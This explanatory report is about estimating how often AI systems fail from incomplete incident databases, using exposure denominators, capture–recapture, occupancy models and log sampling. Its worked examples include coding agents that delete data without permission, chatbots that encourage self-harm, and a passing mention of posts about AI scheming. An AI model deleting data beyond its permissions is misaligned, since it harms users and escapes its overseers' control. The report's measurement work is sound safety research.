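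The criticism about priorities applies most strongly to rankings of harms, companies and countries, and much less to using the archive to find out what can go wrong. In January 2026, a navigation system in Washington state reportedly sent a double-decker bus to a low bridge, and seven people were injured. However rare such crashes are, another transport agency can check whether its own software accounts for the height of its buses. But if the agency searches AIID for a different fault and finds nothing, it can't conclude that the fault never occurs.

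The complaint that reports lack technical detail applies even to studies of a single case. Richards and colleagues describe one exception, a study of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. The researcher could identify 24 sources of risk only because official investigators had published far more detail than journalists usually can. Most incidents in the AIID have no official investigation of this kind.

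Richards and colleagues propose using the archive to study how companies, victims and lawmakers react to failures. The news media's preference for controversy is less of a defect for this purpose, because news coverage is part of what researchers want to understand. They found, for example, that deepfakes by unknown people prompted some of the strongest calls for new laws, while many incidents involving large technology companies drew little or no formal response. However, the number of articles listed for an incident also depends on editors' effort. One prolific submitter reported no longer adding articles about an incident when the coverage contained nothing new or when time ran out. A short list may therefore reflect the submitter's lack of time rather than a lack of public concern.

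## Estimating how often failures happen from incomplete reports

A public database can show how many AI failures people reported. A regulator or customer usually wants to know how often a system fails when people use it. A simple identity connects the two:

expected reports = exposure × failure rate × probability of being reported

Exposure is the amount of use, such as miles driven or conversations held. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure. The probability of being reported is the chance that a failure is recorded in a database.

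Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes data without permission. The table gives invented figures for one year and three possible versions of the next.

| | Year 1 | Year 2: more use | Year 2: more reporting | Year 2: safer agent, far more use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10 million | 20 million | 10 million | 40 million |
| Deletions per run | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
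| Probability of being reported | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Deletions | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Reports | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Reports double to 100 in every version of the second year. But the failure rate stays the same if people only use the agent more or report failures more often, and it is half as high if the agent is safer. The 4.9-fold rise in posts about scheming is ambiguous for the same reason.

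Calculating the failure rate requires the reporting probability as well as the exposure. If an analyst has 100 reports from 20 million runs but knows only that between 1% and 10% of deletions get reported, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000. Trends are easier to estimate, because a constant reporting probability cancels out when the analyst divides one year's rate by another's. But publicity or a new search method can change that probability within weeks.

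### Defining the failure before counting it

An analyst can't choose a denominator for something as vague as "chatbot harm". Mengesha and colleagues therefore propose that analysts begin with a precise question made of four parts, which they call SORT:

- Subject: who or what is at risk.
- Opportunity: what exposes the subject to the harm.
- Risk event: the harm to count.
- Timeframe: the period over which to count it.

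One of their questions concerns conversations between American users and chatbots (subject) in which the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm (opportunity). The question is in how many of these conversations per calendar year (timeframe) the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it (risk event). The subject and opportunity define the denominator, and the risk event defines the numerator.

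The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods. A direct measurement is best, followed by a combination of partial sources, and then a range from experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst should give no estimate. The two trends together place the question in one of four categories:

- Escalating: harm per exposure is rising, and exposure is not falling.
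- Mitigating: exposure is rising, but harm per exposure is not.
- Concentrating: exposure is falling, but harm per exposure is not.
- Receding: harm per exposure is falling, and exposure is not rising.

For the self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues combined several sources. They estimated that American weekly chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to all chatbots and got about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

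OpenAI's published test results on such conversations implied that its default model gave undesirable answers about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. At these rates, the estimated share of relevant conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to 33%. This puts the question in the "mitigating" category, even though the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million.

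AIID's matching incidents rose sixfold over the same period, from 2 to 12. In 2025, AIID had one incident for every 330,000 estimated harmful conversations. This low ratio is not surprising, since most of those conversations presumably led to no injury that a journalist could report. But someone who used AIID alone would have overstated the growth in harm and missed the fall in the rate.

The estimate is rough because OpenAI tested its models on conversations it called "challenging", so the share of bad answers in ordinary ones may be lower. Google had released no comparable figures for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for an error of up to a factor of 2 in each harm estimate and 1.5 in each exposure estimate, so harm per conversation could have fallen by as much as 82% or risen by as much as 73%. They give "mitigating" a weight of 59%, "unclassifiable"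 32% and "escalating" 10%.

### Who holds the denominators?

| Failure | Useful denominator | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crashes | Miles driven autonomously | Operators, and regulators that require them to report it |
| Harmful chatbot answers | Conversations on the same subject | Chatbot companies |
| Agents deleting data | Sessions in which an agent could delete data | Developers, and some employers |
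| Wrongful arrests after a false face match | Arrests that followed a face-recognition search | Individual police forces, if they keep records |
| Deepfake investment scams | People who saw a scam attempt | Probably nobody |

User numbers are the easiest denominators to find because companies often publish them, but they are crude. Someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe and someone who runs coding agents all day both count as one weekly user. Rankings of companies often don't adjust even for user numbers. For example, the high count for OpenAI in the data of Allmendinger and colleagues doesn't show whether its products fail more often, since they also have far more users than most of their competitors.

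The data on self-driving cars are better. American operators must report certain crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, which recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that autonomous vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

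The mileage for 2025 depends on Waymo's share of all autonomous driving. Mengesha and colleagues averaged the total mileages implied by two figures, Waymo's 49% of miles and its 68% of crash reports. The second figure is a questionable guide to mileage because it assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as other autonomous cars. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles using 49% alone and about 7.5 using 68% alone, still a fall in either case.

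Mengesha and colleagues could find no adequate denominator for wrongful arrests and left the question unclassified. The best figure available was the share of American cities whose police use face recognition, which was 20% in a 2020 sample of 268 cities. They had to extrapolate from that figure, and it doesn't measure how often police run searches, since a force that doubles its searches still counts as one user.

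The reporting probability is a larger problem for fraud statistics. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggested that 4.8% of victims of consumer fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. If that share had risen to 7.3%, complaints would have grown by half even if the number of victims had stayed the same.

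### Comparing AIID with mandatory crash reports

Self-driving cars also allow a direct test of how well news-based counts follow a more complete record. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while California had up to 22 collisions.

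The monthly numbers had a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Shifting one series by two months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant. The researchers also used the same rules to assign every month in each series to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two series were in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.06, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

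Some of the disagreement arises because AIID's series included Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents outside California. But a monthly chart of AIID's incidents would still have been a poor guide to collisions in the state. AIID's founder, McGregor, co-wrote the paper that makes this criticism.

Abraham and colleagues also divided AIID's incident counts by autonomous miles driven in California. The raw counts were nearly flat, but incidents per mile declined, which they interpret as a sign that growing deployment rather than growing danger accounts for the incidents. That may be true, but the p-value for the decline was 0.27, meaning that if the rate had not changed, random variation would still produce a trend at least this strong about a quarter of the time.

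No official denominator exists for deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues used GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark, for eight popular open-source programs. They halved the weight of each star every two years. Stars measure programmers' interest better than they measure use. They leave out commercial apps and don't reflect how many fake videos each person makes. The researchers caution that the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk from each use.

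### Recording uneventful use

eBird's complete checklists supply part of a denominator along with the sightings, because observers list every species they identified and record how long they spent and how far they travelled. If a complete checklist doesn't mention a robin, researchers know that someone looked for birds and did not record one. A list of favourite sightings would give them no such information.

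Suppose robins appear on 30 of 100 complete checklists one spring and 60 of 200 the next. The number of sightings has doubled, but observers reported robins on 30% of their outings in both years. The simplest formula is:

reporting frequency = checklists with the species / all complete checklists

This corrects for the number of outings but not for birds that observers miss. Ecologists use occupancy models for that. Darryl MacKenzie and colleagues set out a widely used version in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (2002). It requires several visits to each site and separates ψ, the probability that the species is present, from p, the probability that one visit detects it if it is. The probability that K visits all find nothing is:

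(1 − ψ) + ψ(1 − p)<sup>K</sup>

If no visit to a site finds the species, it is either absent or was missed every time. Suppose it lives at 60 of 100 sites, and each visit to one of those 60 has a 40% chance of finding it. After three visits to each site, observers would have found it at about 47. The pattern of finds and misses at those 47 sites can be used to estimate the chance of finding the species per visit, which then gives an estimate of about 60 occupied sites.

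The model assumes that presence doesn't change between visits, that visits are independent, and that nobody reports a species that isn't there. Detection must also be about equally likely everywhere, unless the model accounts for whatever makes it vary. Public reports of AI failures break several of these assumptions, since a news story can prompt ten people to look for the same fault, and some reports are wrong.

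A complete checklist of AI use would have to include sessions in which nothing went wrong. For example, a few hundred programmers could record every coding-agent session for a month, with the product, version, permissions and number of commands. After each session they would mark each failure on a fixed list as yes, no or unknown. If they recorded six unauthorised deletions in 2,000 sessions, the estimated rate would be 0.3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 0.7%.

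Volunteers would probably be more careful than ordinary users, and they wouldn't report failures they didn't notice. Researchers could reduce both problems by paying a random sample of users to take part and recording their sessions with software, but this would require access to private work. Even so, with a small panel like this, researchers could distinguish growing use from growing failure rates much better than with another million social-media posts.

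Occupancy models would suit a rare fault that might affect many separate organisations. Suppose that 100 hospitals use software to write patient notes, and three reviewers independently check samples of each hospital's notes from the same month for invented diagnoses. An occupancy model could use their results to estimate how many hospitals had the fault, including some where no reviewer found it. A second check of every alleged case would keep out false detections. The method would be useless for a popular chatbot that makes the same mistake somewhere every day, because the fault would always be present.

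### Using the overlap between databases

Capture–recapture estimates how many incidents are missing from two lists by counting how many appear in both. Biologists developed it for animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For two databases, the formula is:

N = n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> / m

Here n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of incidents in each database, m is the number in both, and N is the estimated total. If each database has 100 incidents and they share 25, the first contains a quarter of the second's incidents. If it also contains a quarter of all incidents, the total is 400.

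This requires four assumptions:

- Both databases cover the same kind of event, place and period.
- Researchers correctly identify which records match.
- An incident's presence in one database does not affect its chance of entering the other.
- The incidents that one database is most likely to catch are not also the ones that the other is most likely to catch.

The last assumption fails badly for AI incident databases, because a widely reported failure is likely to enter all of them. Suppose there are 400 incidents, 100 prominent and 300 obscure. Each database independently includes a prominent incident with probability 0.8 and an obscure one with probability 0.05.

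| | Prominent | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Expected in each database | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Expected in both | 64 | 0.75 | 64.75 |

The formula gives 95 × 95 / 64.75, or about 139 incidents. The databases together already contain about 125, so by this estimate they missed only 14, when they actually missed 275.

The usual margin of error would not reveal the mistake. With an overlap of 65, a standard 95% interval is narrow, running from about 128 to 149, but it measures only random variation and is calculated as if all incidents were equally easy to catch.

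Estimating prominent and obscure incidents separately would help in principle. The expected numbers give 80 × 80 / 64 = 100 prominent incidents and 15 × 15 / 0.75 = 300 obscure ones. But an actual overlap must be a whole number, and there is about a 47% chance that the databases would share no obscure incidents, in which case the formula would divide by zero. Chapman's version, (n<sub>1</sub> + 1)(n<sub>2</sub> + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, avoids this, but with 15 incidents in each list, one shared incident instead of none would cut the estimate from 255 to 127.

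Databases also copy incidents from one another. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC was among AIID's most frequent submitters, with 25 incidents. In the earlier example, each database had 100 incidents, and 25 were in both. If one database sends the other 20 randomly chosen incidents, five of which the other already has, the second database grows to 115 incidents and the overlap to 40. The estimate falls from 400 to 288, although the actual number of failures has not changed.

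Other errors raise the estimate. If researchers miss five of the original 25 matches, the estimate rises to 500. A false incident that appears in only one database also raises it. The result is therefore not a guaranteed minimum, although shared news sources will probably make it too low more often than too high.

No published study appears to have used capture–recapture to estimate the number of AI incidents. The closest application is *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), which estimates how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from incomplete computer logs. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the programs that forwarded the logs. A separate ledger recorded the true number of actions.

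Two of the records were logs of messages that the agent's software sent or received. The third was the final state of the environment, such as the files and messages that existed when the agent finished. With all three, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs because of integrity problems, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. Without the final state, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. The shutdowns had interrupted both message logs at the same time, so the logs tended to miss the same actions.

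Two news-based incident databases have much the same weakness as those two message logs. Adding a third database drawn from the same newspapers would help less than adding a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as insurance claims, hospital records or complaints to a regulator.

In another test, Theodoro simulated logs that were about 20% more likely to lose the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before. The equivalent for AI incidents would be a harm that news outlets tend to ignore and that also leaves no insurance claim. Nothing in the calculation would show that such harms were missing.

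Researchers have used overlapping reports to estimate how often other hidden events happen. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) divides incidents into groups and adds an estimate of the unreported incidents in each group to the number on record. It also estimates the size of the unreported incidents, so that the result covers deaths as well as incidents. AI researchers could adapt this method for a narrow question, such as how many patients AI note-taking software harmed in one country. They would need several reporting systems with enough overlap in each group. AI incidents as a whole are far too varied for the method to give a reliable total.

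### Comparing kinds of complaint

Medicine-safety agencies can check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug, even without a count of the people who took it. This method is called disproportionality analysis. The table gives an invented example.

| | Liver injury | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 180 |
| All other drugs | c = 300 | d = 9,700 |

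The reporting odds ratio is:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = (20/180) / (300/9,700) ≈ 3.6

The ratio of 3.6 has a 95% interval of about 2.2 to 5.8, so chance doesn't readily explain why reports about Drug X mention liver injury more often than reports about other drugs do. This is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that people who take Drug X are 3.6 times as likely to suffer liver injury, because the calculation leaves out everyone who took a drug and stayed well.

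*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's review of 37 studies, found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Under-reporting doesn't change the ratio if it affects all of a drug's reactions equally. If only half of the reports about Drug X had arrived, the table would show 10 and 90 instead of 20 and 180, and the ratio would still be 3.6.

Publicity doesn't affect reports of all reactions equally. If a television programme about Drug X and liver injury doubled those reports alone, the ratio would double to 7.2 without any further injuries. Researchers call this stimulated reporting. *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) describes a case from New Zealand, where the inactive ingredients of a thyroid medicine were changed but the active one stayed the same. The country had received 14 reports of side effects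 from the medicine in 30 years. After the change and extensive media coverage of patients' complaints, it received more than 1,400 in 18 months.

AI databases could calculate the same ratio for products and failures. Suppose that 30 of 60 reports about one coding agent involve deleted data, compared with 20 of 100 reports about other agents. The ratio is (30/30) / (20/80), or 4, which would justify investigating how the agent handles permissions.

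However, the ratio would be a bad basis for ranking products. If the developer fixed two thirds of the agent's other faults, the 30 other reports might fall to ten, and the ratio would rise from 4 to 12 even though deletions had not increased. If instead 60 people complained about the agent's privacy policy, the ratio would fall to 1.3 and the deletions would no longer stand out. Many products also have only a few incidents on record, and a new version that behaves differently may be released before the old one has enough reports.

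AI incidents are probably very prone to stimulated reporting, because the databases get many of their records from the news. In its roundup for February to April, AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledges that deepfake scams are prominent in reporting and "therefore reflected in our ingestion trends". Coverage such as The Guardian's article on AIID's analysis of those scams could lead more journalists to look for similar scams, and their articles would then become new records. Comparing reports from before and after a major story would help reveal this effect, provided the database keeps both the event date and the report date.

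### Shares of the news

Another approach is to divide incidents by the amount of AI news, so that a general increase in coverage cancels out. OECD (2026) researchers reported at a conference in January that the number of incidents in AIM was rising but that their share of AI-related news events "remains stable". By September, according to OECD's AIM page, the share had fallen. The formula is:

share = incidents and hazards in AIM / all AI-related news events that AIM examines

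Suppose AIM finds 10 incidents among 1,000 news events one day and 20 among 3,000 a year later. The number of incidents has doubled, but their share of news events has fallen from 1% to 0.67%. The share could fall even if AI systems had become more likely to fail, because the denominator measures how much the press writes about AI, which may have little to do with how much people use it.

The share itself is also uncertain. OECD's methodology page gives two figures for AIM's output, around 10 incidents or hazards from 1,000 events a day and an average of 30 a day, which imply shares of 1% and 3%. If AIM's method before November 2024 classified events as incidents or hazards more readily, the change in method could also explain part of an apparent fall in the share.

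Shares are more useful than counts for comparing types of incident. The OECD's February 2026 paper on trends divides media-reported incidents and hazards into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It identifies three patterns in their shares of coverage: increasing, intermittent and declining. If journalists covered every kind of AI failure twice as much, every count would double but the shares would stay the same.

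A problem can grow even as its share of incidents falls. Suppose privacy accounts for 200 of 1,000 incidents one year and 300 of 2,000 the next, because a surge in deepfakes has raised the total. Its share falls from 20% to 15% while its count rises by half. An official who cut the privacy budget because of the declining share would be making a mistake.

Counts by type can rule out the simplest explanation for a rising total, which is that every kind of failure is getting equally more scrutiny. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) writes that AIID's reports of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022. Atherton told Booth that greater media scrutiny explains part of the overall rise. An equal increase in scrutiny could not make some counts fall while others rose. But journalists may have shifted their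 attention from discrimination to scams, which could explain the pattern.

### Sampling companies' logs

A company can avoid much of this guesswork by drawing a random sample of its own usage logs. The basic estimate is:

failure rate = failures in the sample / conversations in the sample

If reviewers find 150 failures in 100,000 randomly chosen conversations, the rate is 0.15%, with a 95% interval from about 0.13% to 0.18%. This estimate doesn't depend on users noticing or reporting failures, because the sample provides both the numerator and the denominator. Multiplying the rate by the company's total number of conversations estimates how many such failures occurred in all.

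Measuring rare failures takes much larger samples. If a company finds none in 100,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000. For a product with a billion conversations a week, that would mean up to about 30,000 failures a week. People can't read enough conversations to measure rates this low, so companies use software to find likely cases.

When a failure is rare, even software with a low false-positive rate can flag more false cases than real ones, as could happen in the search for scheming on X. Mengesha and colleagues note that OpenAI made a similar point about its figures on suicidal conversations.

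A better procedure is to have people check random samples of both the conversations that the program flagged and those that it did not:

failure rate = (share flagged × share of flagged that are real) + (share not flagged × share of those that are real)

If the program flags 0.5% of conversations and reviewers judge 30% of these to be real failures, flagged conversations contribute 0.15 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If reviewers then find two failures among 4,000 unflagged conversations, these contribute another 0.05 points, for a total of 0.20%. Because the second figure is based on only two cases, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16% to 0.33%. Reading more unflagged conversations would narrow this range most.

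Logs also have gaps. A sample would miss conversations with customers whose agreements keep the company from storing them, perhaps including hospitals and law firms. A log can show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but usually not whether the user followed it. Deepfakes that people make with downloaded software may leave no company log. Surveys of randomly chosen people can cover some of these harms, although respondents can report only what they noticed and remember.

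The larger difficulty is that outsiders depend on the company for access and candour. A company chooses which failures to measure, how to define them and whether to publish the results. It could report a falling rate after narrowing its definition of a failure, or publish figures for suicide but not for fraud. Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot analyse incident data or hold developers accountable when the records stay inside the company.

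An independent auditor could draw the sample and check the labels without publishing anyone's conversations. The company could commit to a definition of failure before the audit begins and, whenever it changes its detection program, run the old and new versions on the same sample. This would make it easier to tell whether the failure rate had changed or only the method of measuring it.

Even one audited rate would make public databases more useful. Suppose an audit implied that a company's agents made 10,000 unauthorised deletions in a year, and AIID contained 50 of them. The reporting probability would be 0.5%. Researchers could not safely apply that figure to hiring software or to a company with fewer English-speaking users, but they could repeat the audit the next year. If AIID's count doubled and the audited rate stayed the same, they would look for the cause in greater use or more reporting.
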